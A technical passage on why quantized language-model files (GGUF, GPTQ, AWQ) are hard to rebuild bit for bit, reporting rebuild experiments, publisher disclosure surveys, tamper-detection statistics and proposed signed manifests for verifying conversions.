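Let X hold the inputs that a layer receives on the calibration text, one column per token. The squared error in a row's output has the second-derivative matrix, or Hessian, **H = 2XXᵀ**. After rounding weight k to ŵₖ, GPTQ updates every later weight j in the row:

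**wⱼ ← wⱼ − (wₖ − ŵₖ) · [H⁻¹]ₖⱼ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ**

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the part of H that belongs to the weights not yet rounded when step k begins. Implementations don't recompute this inverse at each step. They get all the rows they need from a single matrix factorization.

The last two weights of the example block are 0.33 and 0.05, and the scale is still 0.1. Suppose their inputs are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8. GPTQ rounds 0.33 to 0.3, which is 0.03 too low, and compensates by adding 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 to the other weight. That weight becomes 0.074, which is no longer halfway between codes 0 and 1, so it gets code 1. This is clearly the better code because the two errors now have opposite signs and mostly cancel out. If the inputs were uncorrelated, GPTQ would make no adjustment and would give the same codes as round-to-nearest.

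The stored codes depend on the order in which the weights are rounded. If rounding starts with 0.05 instead and the tie goes to 0, the other weight rises by 0.04 to 0.37 and gets the code 4. The same weights and data then produce 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 1. Some versions of GPTQ process columns from left to right, and others sort them by the diagonal of H so that the columns with the strongest inputs come first. In a sorted run, a tiny change in H can swap the order of two columns.

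The recipe also needs a damping constant. H may be impossible to invert, for example if some input is always zero, so implementations add a small number to its diagonal, usually 1% of the diagonal's average. In the example, this shrinks the adjustment from 0.024 to about 0.0238. The rounded result stays the same here, but a weight near a tie could round differently. The group size also matters because many versions compute the scale for each group of columns only when they reach that group, using weights that earlier steps have already adjusted.

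Rounding in the arithmetic can also change the codes GPTQ chooses. The original experiments used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each entry of H is a sum of 262,144 products. A graphics processor adds these in an order that depends on its model, its software libraries and the batch size, so the rounded sums can differ. Inverting H can magnify the differences. Once one code changes, the adjustment carries the change along the row. GPTQ also usually computes each layer's inputs by running the text through the layers it has already quantized, so a changed code in the first layer can reach every later one. These differences don't make the quantized model worse, but they make an exact match on different hardware unlikely unless someone has designed the pipeline for it.

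A publisher could avoid part of the problem by committing to H itself, as llama.cpp users can with the importance matrix, but H is much larger. For Llama 3.1 8B, the importance matrix for all 32 layers holds about 1.2 million numbers, or 5 MB in FP32. The Hessians for the same layers have about 4.1 billion distinct entries, or 16 GB, as much as the 16-bit model. So in practice, C for a GPTQ model is the calibration text, and the verifier has to repeat the run.

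### AWQ

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization; Ji Lin and colleagues, 2023) rescales the weights before rounding them and leaves the rounding rule unchanged. Multiplying column j of a weight matrix by a factor tⱼ and dividing the matching input by tⱼ leaves the layer's output unchanged in exact arithmetic. After quantization, rounding errors in that column shrink by a factor of tⱼ when the server undoes the scaling, provided that the block's scale stays about the same.

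Suppose the fourth input in the example block is much stronger than the others and AWQ sets t₄ = 2. The block becomes 0.21, −0.70, 0.33, 0.10. The scale is still 0.1, and the codes are 2, −7, 3 and 1. The last code decodes to 0.1, and dividing by 2 gives exactly 0.05, the original weight.

AWQ chooses the factors with a one-dimensional search:

**tⱼ = aⱼ^α,  with α chosen to minimize ‖Q(W·diag(t))·diag(t)⁻¹·X − W·X‖²**

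Here aⱼ is the average magnitude of input j on the calibration text, Q is round-to-nearest followed by decoding, and the search usually tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and larger values protect the strong inputs more. If the average magnitudes were 1, 1, 1 and 4, α = 0.5 would give the factor of 2 in the example. Many implementations then run a second search, which clips the largest weights in a group if this lowers the error.

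AWQ needs no matrix inverse and carries no errors from one weight to the next, so small numerical differences have fewer ways to spread. But its search compares errors computed on a graphics processor. If two values of α are nearly tied, another machine can pick the other one, which changes the factors for a whole layer and a large share of its codes. AWQ also usually folds the division by tⱼ into the tensor before the layer, often a normalization weight, so a correct AWQ model can differ from the checkpoint even in unquantized tensors.

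### Why "INT4" does not identify a model

Every method above except Q8_0 can produce output that a publisher might call INT4 or 4-bit, but the methods store different numbers for the same four weights. The table treats the four weights as a complete block and omits rounding of the scale. The Q4_0 row follows llama.cpp's rule without an importance matrix, which divides the weight of largest magnitude by −8 rather than 7.

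| Method | Scale | Codes | Decoded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, ties to even | 0.1 | 2, −7, 3, 0 | 0.20, −0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| Q4_0 | 0.0875 | 2, −8, 4, 1 | 0.175, −0.70, 0.35, 0.0875 |
| Q4_K, first guess before the search | 0.0687, minimum 0.70 | 13, 0, 15, 11 | 0.193, −0.70, 0.33, 0.055 |
| GPTQ, last two inputs correlated | 0.1 | 2, −7, 3, 1 | 0.20, −0.70, 0.30, 0.10 |
| AWQ, fourth column doubled | 0.1 | 2, −7, 3, 1 | 0.20, −0.70, 0.30, 0.05 |

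The GPTQ and AWQ rows have the same scale and codes but describe different weights, because the AWQ model stores part of the information in another tensor.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, says that instead of a bare "INT4", a record should list the checkpoint, the method, the group size, the calibration data, the precision of weights and activations, the layers left out, the runtime kernels, the engine version and the hardware. The kernels, engine version and hardware mostly affect how a finished file runs. For a claim about conversion, the equivalents are the quantizer's release, its build and the machine it ran on. Such details are easily lost. For an AWQ version of Qwen3-14B that Verma tested, the surviving notes record neither the repository revision nor the calibration set, so Verma limits the result to that particular file and doesn't claim that anyone could reproduce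 the file byte for byte.

### What each method depends on

For the llama.cpp formats, an ordinary processor and a short list of fixed values are enough to determine the file. GPTQ and AWQ also require running the whole model over a calibration text. The table's W column shows which weights can affect a single stored code once the recipe and the calibration statistics are fixed.

| Method | W | R | C | E |
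|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | The weight's own block | Block size, divisor, tie rule, precision of the division | None | No effect if R is complete |
| Q8_0 | Block of 32 | Format and release | None | Little effect with the reference code; the fast versions round differently |
| Q4_K without a matrix | Superblock of 256 | Format and release, which fix the search | None | Merging of multiplications and additions |
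| Q4_K with a matrix | Superblock of 256 | Format and release, which fix a different search | One number per column | As above, plus the environment that produced the matrix |
| GPTQ | Earlier weights in the row and the rest of its group | Group size, column order, damping, tie rule | Calibration text, or the Hessians computed from it | Graphics processor, libraries and batch size |
| AWQ | The weight's own group, plus all weights that share the search for α | Group size, values of α, clipping rule, tie rule | Calibration text, or the layer inputs computed from it | Graphics processor, libraries and batch size |

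## Recomputing published GGUF files

llama.cpp's quantizer is deterministic when the same binary runs on the same machine. Liu and Tsai compared an Apple M4 with an x86 Linux PC. On each machine, they compiled llama.cpp release b10448 in two ways and used each build to quantize the model to four formats, without an importance matrix. They ran each of the sixteen combinations ten times, and all ten runs of any given combination produced the same hash.

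With default builds, the two machines wrote identical Q8_0 files but different Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files. Quantization searches for block scales in those three presets but not in Q8_0. The metadata was identical, so only the weights differed. In the Q4_K_M files, about 0.22% of the weights (more than two million) differed, typically by about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor.

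Liu and Tsai repeated the Q4_K_M test with 7B and 14B versions of the model, and the share of differing bytes grew with size. For these two sizes, they compared two builds on the Mac instead of two machines. This substitution is reasonable because both comparisons gave exactly the same differences at 1.5B.

### How a compiler changes the weights

The cause is floating-point contraction, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. The example below again uses three significant digits and shows the effect on a stored weight in a block whose minimum is 0.

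1. The quantizer computes the error of a candidate scale. Suppose the last step is 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Separate instructions round it to 5.61 before subtracting, which gives 0.01. A merged instruction keeps the exact product until after the subtraction and gives 0.0088.
2. The quantizer compares this error with that of a rival scale, say 0.0095. The build with merged instructions picks the first candidate, because 0.0088 is smaller. The build with separate instructions picks the rival.
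3. The quantizer divides each weight by the winning scale and rounds. If the first candidate is 0.0700 and the rival is 0.0712, a weight of 0.247 gives 3.53 with one and 3.47 with the other. Its code is 4 in one file and 3 in the other.
4. The server decodes the weight as 0.280 from one file and 0.214 from the other. Both values are wrong by about 0.033, so neither file is the better one.

The real program works in FP32, which carries about seven significant digits, so two candidates rarely come close enough for this to matter. But the 1.5B model has about 34 million Q4_K blocks, and a near-tie in any one of them can change a tensor's hash.

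Whether the compiler merges the two operations depends on the processor and the compiler's defaults. In b10448, the quantization code compiles for a generic x86 processor, which has no merged instruction, so the PC's default build kept the operations separate. Arm processors such as the M4 have one, and clang, the compiler on the Mac, uses it by default.

These defaults can also change between compiler versions. According to *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, an issue report from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, Apple's clang began to contract by default in version 14. The developers noticed because reorganizing their code changed its output, which they had expected to stay identical to the last bit. A record of the environment therefore needs the compiler's version as well as its name, unless it states the contraction setting directly.

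### Turning contraction off

The option `-ffp-contract=off` stops the compiler from merging the two operations. When Liu and Tsai compiled llama.cpp with it, the two machines produced identical files in all four formats. The files also matched between machines when they used an importance matrix and the much older release b3772.

The option has almost no effect on quality. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the Q4_K_M file made with contraction off had a perplexity of 10.750, compared with 10.744 for the default build. The difference of 0.006 (0.06%) has a standard error of 0.005, so it could be chance. Liu and Tsai measured only one model, one format and one text, but a larger effect elsewhere would be surprising because both builds minimize the same error and differ mostly where two candidates are nearly tied.

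Even with the option, some Q8_0 files in release b9222 differ between Arm and x86 in blocks where every weight is zero. The block scale is also zero, so every code decodes to zero and the two files describe the same model but have different hashes. Liu and Tsai attribute this to how each processor's code rounds zero divided by zero. The quantizer could avoid the difference by always writing the same codes for an all-zero block. Until it does, the publisher also has to record the processor type.

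In July 2026, a developer with the GitHub name theadamdanielsson proposed in pull request 25353 that llama.cpp always compile its quantization code with contraction off. Liu and Tsai list the pull request as still open in September 2026. The project has since reached version 1.0.0, which Bevenius (2026) announced in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* on November 13. Anyone rebuilding a file with a release from after September will need to check that release's build files to see whether it sets the option. Publishers can already set the option themselves when they compile llama.cpp.

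The same developer runs ggufpacker, a tool that stores the quantized versions of a model as recipes with fixed inputs. It uses public build servers to check that different machines rebuild the same bytes. For files made with contraction off, it publishes a record of each match. Liu and Tsai credit this project and the pull request with finding the divergence and its cause, which they then reproduced independently.

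Files made before the fix are harder to rebuild with ggufpacker. The project reports that Q8_0 files rebuild exactly, but that most files in the K formats, such as Q4_K, need a correction after the rebuild, and ggufpacker can't certify those. This limit is sensible because a large enough correction can turn an honest rebuild into any file, including a doctored one, so matching the published bytes that way proves nothing about how the publisher made them.

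### What publishers disclose

A verifier needs these details to rebuild someone else's file, so Liu and Tsai surveyed what publishers disclose. In August 2026 they listed the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each one they chose a representative file, a Q4_K_M where possible, and read its metadata, which meant downloading 8 to 16 MB per repository instead of several gigabytes. They also searched all 198 model cards.

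To pass, a repository had to disclose the source weights, any importance matrix, the quantizer's release and the build environment. No repository passed.

| What the repository discloses | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix are obtainable | 148 |
| The same, but the repository itself must hold a full-precision GGUF | 111 |
| The model card names the llama.cpp release | 19 |
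| The metadata or card names the compiler, processor type or contraction setting | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper bound. It includes every repository whose named base model has public full-precision weights, but for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights, not the ones that were quantized. The count also treats a file with no trace of an importance matrix as made without one, although llama.cpp has an option that hides the trace.

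Of the 19 cards that name a release, 18 use the standard templates of two publishers, so the count could rise quickly if a few large publishers changed their practice. Sixty cards mention platforms such as Apple Silicon or AVX, but only in connection with running the model. Apart from release names, the only information about a build was a partial list of build flags on one card.

The score of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, and it was close to inevitable. GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's release, the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting. Its `general.quantization_version` field records the revision of the storage format rather than the release of the quantizer. No file could have passed on its metadata alone, and Liu and Tsai looked for the environment in only one other place, the model card.

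If a publisher didn't record the environment used to make a file, a verifier can still guess it, rebuild the file and compare hashes. A match is good evidence, but a mismatch may only mean that the guess was wrong, which is why Liu and Tsai require a record of the environment.

The guess may hardly matter for some formats. Of the 198 representative files, 154 use a format whose scales come from a search, and Liu and Tsai expect these files to depend on the build. Another 23 are Q8_0 or Q4_0 files, where the dependence is weaker or untested. The remaining 21 are 16-bit files, image-processing components and custom formats.

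Guessing is easiest when the model card names the release, because only the compiler, its settings and the processor type are then unknown. Otherwise, the verifier has thousands of numbered builds to consider. The upload date narrows the range, and many neighbouring builds contain the same quantization code, so a search may still be practical. Nobody has yet run such a search across all the obtainable repositories.

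### Rebuilding ten published files

Liu and Tsai tried recomputing published GGUF files from four of the 198 repositories, all from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each of the four offers a full-precision GGUF and the importance matrix, and its card names the llama.cpp release used. Three hold Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, which bartowski quantized with release b9222. The fourth holds Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quantized with b3772.

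Liu and Tsai rebuilt the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from each repository, eight in all. They compared the hash of each tensor but left out the metadata, because the quantizer writes the importance matrix's local path there. They also rebuilt two files of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B that bartowski had made with the newer release b10603.

The table gives the number of matching tensors. "Card" means that Liu and Tsai used the named release, the published matrix and the stock preset. "Recipe" means that they also copied the format of every tensor from the published file. The x86 columns are for the default build.

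| File | Tensors | x86, card | x86, recipe | Arm default, recipe | Arm contraction off, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | **335** | 193 | **335** |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | **335** | 193 | **335** |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | **441** | 252 | **441** |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 | 334 |
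| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | **441** | **441** | **441** |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | **339** | **339** | **339** | **339** |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Granite 4.2 3B Q4_K_M | 363 | 263 | **363** | not tested | not tested |
| Granite 4.2 3B Q8_0 | 363 | **363** | **363** | not tested | not tested |

The card alone was enough to reproduce only one of the eight Qwen files, the Q8_0 version of the 7B model. It was not enough to reproduce any Q4_K_M file on either machine. For the 0.8B model's Q4_K_M file, 140 of the 335 tensors matched on the Mac's default build and 260 matched on the PC.

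**The recipe** accounts for every remaining mismatch in the Qwen3.5 files on the PC. These models combine attention layers with state-space layers. In the Q4_K_M files, bartowski kept the state-space tensors at 32 bits and gave some other tensors more bits than the stock preset does. Liu and Tsai copied the few hundred format labels from the published file's header and repeated the run. Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page lists an option that takes such labels from a file.

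For the 0.8B model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions in the repository on the PC. None matched the published files when they used the name on the card, but all matched when they used the recipe.

A verifier can copy the recipe from the file under test without making the check circular, because once the formats are fixed, the source weights, the matrix and the program determine every scale and code. A match confirms all of them, but it doesn't show that the formats were a good choice or the ones a reader would expect from the name Q4_K_M.

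The gap appears in the Granite files as well as the Qwen3.5 ones. The hidden recipe was different here because bartowski gave extra bits to the attention tensors, and supplying it raised the match from 263 tensors to all 363. IBM also publishes a Q4_K_M version of this model, made with its own pipeline, and lists release b9850 for it. So a user can find two honestly made files of the same model under the same format name, and their hashes probably differ.

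**The build setting** changed the results on the Mac. With the recipe and a default build, the Mac reproduced 193 of the 335 tensors in the smallest Q4_K_M file. With contraction off, it reproduced all the tensors in that file and in the Q4_K_M files of the other two Qwen3.5 models. The Q8_0 files of the 0.8B and 2B models still had one mismatched tensor each because of the all-zero blocks.

With the recipe and the right build setting, seven of the eight Qwen files matched on x86 and five on Arm. Three of the matches are Q4_K_M files that represent their repositories in the census. A verifier who reads the recipe from the header and guesses the environment can therefore rebuild at least 3 of the 198 files. The number could be far higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from a trial of one unusually open publisher.

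### The older release that never matched

Liu and Tsai tried six builds, using two compilers on Arm and one on x86, each with contraction on and off, and none produced a file that matched the published Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B. The stock preset gives the same formats as the published file, so the recipe isn't the cause of the mismatch.

The model has 28 layers and 339 tensors, of which 141 are normalization weights and biases that llama.cpp doesn't quantize. Five of the six builds matched exactly 141 tensors, so they probably reproduced none of the quantized ones. The default x86 build matched 29 more, which is also the number of tensors that the preset stores in Q6_K for a 28-layer model. This build probably got all the Q6_K tensors right and all the Q4_K tensors wrong, though Liu and Tsai don't report which ones matched.

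Release b3772 compiles the quantization code with `-march=native`, which lets the compiler use every instruction that the builder's processor supports. The program, and so the quantized file, can then depend on the chip in the publisher's machine. On modern x86 chips, those instructions include the merged multiplication and addition, so even two x86 machines can produce different files.

Linux distributions had a different problem with `-march=native`. Their packagers want anyone who compiles a program to get the same binary, and the option prevents this. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) changed llama.cpp's build scripts to drop the option when the builder sets a variable that several distributions use to request reproducible builds. In the later releases that Liu and Tsai tested, the quantization code compiles for a generic processor anyway, which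 is a large part of why files from those releases were easier to rebuild.

A second file from b3772 gave the same result. Liu and Tsai rebuilt the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from the repository whose 16-bit file they had reproduced exactly from Qwen's checkpoint. None of their four builds produced a file that matched the published one. The two builds with contraction off produced identical files, while the two default builds produced files that differed from those and from each other.

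The publisher's environment may differ from the tested ones in compiler version, chip or something else, and Liu and Tsai did not find out which. Many older files may have the same problem. If nobody remembers which machine made a file, the practical remedy is to quantize the model again with a recent release and contraction off, and to publish the new file with a full record.

### The importance matrix could not be recomputed

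All the rebuilds of published files took bartowski's importance matrix as given. A stricter verifier would recompute it from the calibration text. Liu and Tsai tried this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same source weights, the stated release, and the text that the card links to, with a matching hash.

The new matrix covered the same 186 tensors as the published one, with the same token count for each, but none of the tensors had bit-identical importance values. The median difference from the published values was about 1 part in 18,000 on both the Mac and the PC. The two machines' values also differed from each other, by about 1 part in 45,000.

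Turning off contraction left the Mac's matrix unchanged, so contraction is not the cause here. The order of additions is the more likely cause, both in the averages over the calibration text and in the model's earlier layers, which supply the inputs. None of the tested builds ran on a graphics processor. If bartowski used one, it could explain why neither machine matched, but Liu and Tsai conclude only that the published matrix presumably came from a summing method they didn't test.

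Such small differences still change the served model. Liu and Tsai quantized the 0.8B model again with their own matrix, using the same recipe and build setting that had reproduced the published file exactly, and 141 of the 335 tensors differed. These are probably almost all the tensors whose scale search uses the matrix, since the Mac's default build had failed to reproduce a similar number, 142, with the published matrix. The effect on quality is presumably tiny, but Liu and Tsai don't report measuring it.

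An exact rebuild therefore requires the publisher's matrix file, not just the calibration text. A matrix recomputed from that text can still serve as a rough check. If it agrees with the published one to within about 0.01%, the published one probably came from the stated text, although a cheating quantizer could have made small changes within that margin.

### Quantizers that run on graphics processors

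No published study appears to have tested whether GPTQ or AWQ gives bit-exact results on different machines. Liu and Tsai exclude both from their scope, along with bitsandbytes, a library that quantizes weights at load time. They reasonably suggest that such methods may need hardware attestation, but they base this on how the methods work, not on measurements.

llama.cpp itself is less exposed to the problem. It quantizes on the ordinary processor even in a build that supports Nvidia's graphics processors, so such a build should write the same file, though Liu and Tsai didn't check this. A graphics processor matters there mainly when it computes the importance matrix, and a publisher can avoid that problem by releasing the matrix.

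GPTQ has no such shortcut because its Hessians are so large. It may also be hard to reproduce, since it depends on sums similar to those in the matrix that failed to recompute, and it has more ways to magnify a small difference. AWQ has fewer ways to do so, and its results may be reproducible more often. bitsandbytes sets each block's scale from its largest weight and uses no calibration text, so it may be as repeatable as Q8_0.

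As an inexpensive first test, someone could run each quantizer twice on one graphics card and once on a different model of card, with the same weights, calibration text and software versions, and count the codes that differ. If the two runs on the same card matched, re-derivation would work for anyone with access to that card. If they differed, the developers would first have to make their software add numbers in a fixed order.

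## What a verifier can conclude from recomputation

If a verifier runs the stated conversion on the stated inputs and gets the published hash, the published file is a correct output of that conversion, even if the verifier had to guess the environment. A mismatch is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many different files an honest run could have produced.

### The one-output condition

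Liu and Tsai collect all the files that honest runs could produce in one set:

**A = { T(W, R, C, M; E) : E is an allowed environment }**

If A contains exactly one file, any other file is not the stated result, and one honest rebuild is enough to detect it. This assumes only that the hash function is sound and that at least one rebuilder ran the conversion on the committed inputs. A mismatch proves only that the publisher's statement is false. The publisher may have tampered with the file or written down the wrong release number.

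If A contains several files, a mismatch alone proves nothing, since an honest publisher may have used a different compiler. The verifier can try to list every file in A and accept the published one if it is on the list, but this works only if the list is complete. For example, rebuilding the older Qwen2.5-1.5B file produced three different outputs, and a verifier who assumed these were all of A would have accused the publisher without good evidence.

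A verifier can make A smaller by copying a fully recorded environment, which leaves only one to consider, or by turning off floating-point contraction, which makes many environments agree. The second method is more convenient because rebuilders can use their own machines. However, this agreement has been shown only in tests on two kinds of processor and a few releases, and the all-zero blocks in Q8_0 show that there are exceptions. If a mismatch comes from an untested platform, someone should repeat the rebuild on a tested one before drawing conclusions.

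A match doesn't show that the inputs were good. The publisher could have chosen a strange importance matrix, or started from weights prepared so that quantizing them faithfully does harm, and a correct recomputation would still match.

### Telling honest differences from altered weights

When A contains several files, a verifier can still check whether the differences between them look like ones a compiler would produce. Liu and Tsai tested this, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They decoded two files and divided the difference in each weight by the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor.

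Liu and Tsai imitated tampering by changing randomly chosen codes in an honest rebuild by one. In Q4_K, this moves a weight by a full quantization step, typically 0.27 standard deviations, which is about 20 times the typical difference between two honest builds.

They then counted the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The *detection floor* is the smallest share of altered weights at which this count separates altered tensors from unaltered ones almost perfectly. For Q4_K, it is 0.02% if the verifier knows the release and compares two particular builds on an Arm machine. For the same two builds, it is 0.005% for Q5_K and IQ4_XS, and 0.05% for Q6_K, whose steps are mostly smaller than the 0.1 standard deviation threshold.

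The floor rises with the range of environments the verifier has to allow for. Honest Q4_K differences above the 0.1 mark are about ten times as common when one of the builds targets a specific x86 chip, and the floor for a single tensor rises to 0.1%. A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to allow for the noisiest case. Liu and Tsai therefore set one threshold for the whole model at 0.19%, the largest share they saw in five honest comparisons. With this threshold, they flagged every model with at least 0.2% of its weights altered and did not flag a published file they had kept out of the calibration.

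The 1.5B model has about 1.1 billion Q4_K weights, so roughly two million of them could change by one step and pass as compiler noise. If the verifier knows which two environments to compare, that number falls to about 200,000.

This count misses a handful of large changes, so Liu and Tsai also measured the largest single change in the model. No honest Q4_K file exceeded 2.36 standard deviations, while moving one code as far as possible gave at least 2.40. The margin is thin and comes from six pairs of environments and one model family, so an honest build from a new environment could easily cross it.

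Targeted edits can escape all of these statistics. A clean result is decent evidence against random corruption or careless large-scale changes, but not against deliberate cheating. Liu and Tsai therefore base their protocol on exact recomputation.

### Checking a random sample

Unlike with GPTQ, a verifier can recompute Q4_K superblocks one at a time, without recomputing the whole file, because they don't depend on each other.

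Suppose a file has N blocks and a cheating quantizer has altered m of them. After the quantizer commits to the file, the verifier picks k blocks at random. The first pick misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − m/N. After each miss, fewer blocks remain but all m altered ones are still among them, so the next pick is slightly more likely to hit. The chance of missing k times in a row is therefore at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ,

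**P(detection) ≥ 1 − exp(−km/N)**

For 95% detection, exp(−km/N) has to equal 0.05, which gives k = (N/m) · ln 20, or about 3N/m. A 7B model has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them are altered, N/m is 270,000 and the verifier has to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file. The exact answer is about 797,000, slightly below this bound.

| Altered blocks out of 27 million | Blocks to check for 95% detection | Share of the file |
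|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 300 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 810,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 25,650,000 | 95% |

A verifier that checks 3% of a file also has to know that each block is genuine, which adds to the data it needs. The usual tool is a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the blocks, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single root remains. To prove that one block belongs under the root, the publisher supplies about 25 other hashes of 32 bytes each. That is 800 bytes for a 144-byte superblock, and about 0.65 GB for 810,000 superblocks, although sharing hashes between blocks reduces this several-fold.

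The source weights are a bigger obstacle. If the developer published an ordinary hash of W, the verifier can't authenticate part of W without downloading all of it, which is about 14 GB here. Once the verifier has W, sampling saves only computing time, and quantizing a 7B model usually takes minutes. Liu and Tsai recommend recomputing the whole file whenever possible.

Sampling is worth doing if the developer has also committed to W with a Merkle tree and the suspected change is widespread. A different source model or recipe would change a large share of the blocks, so a few dozen checks would expose it. Users could divide up the search for rarer changes. If 1,000 users of the same file each checked 810 random blocks and reported any failure, together they would have the same 95% chance of detecting 100 altered blocks, and each would need only about a megabyte of source data. But sampling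 still requires the one-output condition, because if honest builds can disagree, a mismatch in one block is as ambiguous as a mismatch in the whole file.

### A manifest that is enough to rebuild from

For a quantized GGUF file, the survey and the rebuilds described above suggest that a sufficient manifest would contain:

- the hash of the exact file that entered the quantizer (W)
- the number format of every tensor, not just a preset name (R)
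- the hash of the importance matrix file, or a statement that there was none (C)
- the hash of the metadata, including the chat template and tokenizer (M)
- the llama.cpp release, the compiler and its version, the build flags and the processor type (E)
- the hash of the resulting file (Q).

Releases that tune the program to the builder's own chip, as b3772 did, also need the exact chip model. The metadata can contain the importance matrix's local path, so the publisher should either leave that entry out of the hash or use the same neutral path every time. If W is the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF, a second manifest for the format conversion can connect W to the checkpoint the developer signed.

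Whoever ran the conversion should sign the manifest, so that the publisher can't later deny making the claims in it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes how users can treat signed claims. A user first decides whether to trust the signer, then believes the claim if the signature is valid, and trusts the signer less if the claim turns out to be false. This depends on somebody finding the false claims, which recomputation does if the one-output condition holds.

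Users who rely on independent rebuilders can look up the file's hash in the public log and check for signed matches from rebuilders they trust. The log is most useful for reports of mismatches, because a publisher can't quietly remove them. If two rebuilders disagree about a conversion that has only one correct output, anyone can resolve the disagreement by running the conversion again.

Most of the software for this exists. The in-toto framework defines signed records of build steps, Sigstore runs a public log of signatures called Rekor, and ggufpacker can rebuild the model file.

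### What the standards require

Four existing schemes could carry this manifest, but none of them requires all of it.

OpenSSF Model Signing is the simplest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of a model's files with a hash for each. If the publisher includes W and the importance matrix in the same bundle, the list contains their hashes but doesn't identify them as the inputs that produced Q. The format has an optional section for custom fields. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a program for making these signatures, its developers plan to store model-card information inside the signed statement. A conversion manifest could go there too.

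*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer, including a record for quantization. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet and has not adopted it. The quantization record contains the hashes of W and Q, a method name such as "gguf-q4_k_m", the release name and hash of the quantizing program, and the rounding error in each layer. It leaves out the importance matrix, the build flags and the format of each tensor. The program's hash identifies a binary, but a rebuilder who doesn't have that binary can't recreate it from the hash. Liu and Tsai read the August 2026 revision and found the same gaps in calibration data and environment.

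Sharif suggests rejecting a quantized model if the error in any layer exceeds a tolerance. This is a weak test of faithfulness because ordinary rounding already causes a lot of error. If rounding errors are spread evenly over one quantization step, their mean square is 1/12 of a squared step. Moving 0.2% of the codes by one step in random directions raises the mean square by only 2.4%. The largest error in each layer, which the draft also records, is more sensitive to big changes. The procedure for checking a full chain is to verify signatures and compare hashes, without repeating the quantization.

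CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, which list a product's parts. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardizes version 1.7, which supports bills of materials for machine-learning models (ML-BOMs). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) tells producers to record quantization, format conversion and pruning in a model's pedigree, a list of the models it came from. The guide's example gives the parent model's name and repository but no revision, so it doesn't uniquely identify W. The standard also has a place to describe how a component was made, where a full manifest would fit, but Liu and Tsai found no requirement to include the calibration data or enough detail to recreate the environment.

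CycloneDX v2.0 may suit rebuild results better than the current version. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, it is due in autumn 2026, and each finding in a document will carry its method, tool, evidence and author. A supplier's finding can appear next to a different one from an independent auditor.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for securing software builds. Its format for build records is the closest in structure to the manifest. It requires the build type, the parameters users can set and the identity of the build platform. The platform's own settings are optional, even though a rebuilder may need them, and the list of input files is only "best effort". These gaps fit SLSA's aim of letting users rely on a small number of well-secured build platforms. SLSA explicitly does not cover organizations that deliberately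 produce malicious software, such as a cheating quantizer.

| Part of the manifest | OpenSSF Model Signing | Sharif's draft | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SLSA build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Hash | Hash | Repository, revision and file name | Hash |
| W | Only if bundled with Q | Hash | Named parent model | Best effort |
| R | No | Preset name | Not required | The settings a user can choose |
| C | Only if bundled with Q | No | Not required | Best effort |
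| E | No | Release name and program hash | Not required | Optional |

SLSA is probably the quickest way to get a usable standard. Anyone can define a new build type with its own list of parameters, so llama.cpp's developers could publish one for GGUF quantization that makes the importance matrix and the environment mandatory. They could also make "contraction off" part of the definition, so publishers wouldn't have to record it each time. Liu and Tsai recommend such a profile.

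Publishers face little outside pressure to do any of this. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency and 17 other organizations published new minimum contents for software bills of materials, which cover AI systems and include component hashes and signatures. They create no new legal requirement, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

### Attesting a conversion

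If honest runs disagree and nobody can list all the possible outputs, as may be the case for GPTQ and AWQ, hardware attestation can still connect Q to W. It works in four steps:

1. The quantizing program starts inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware records a hash of the program.
2. The program hashes W, the recipe and the calibration data as it loads them.
3. It runs the conversion and hashes Q before the file leaves the protected area.
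4. The hardware signs all of these hashes together.

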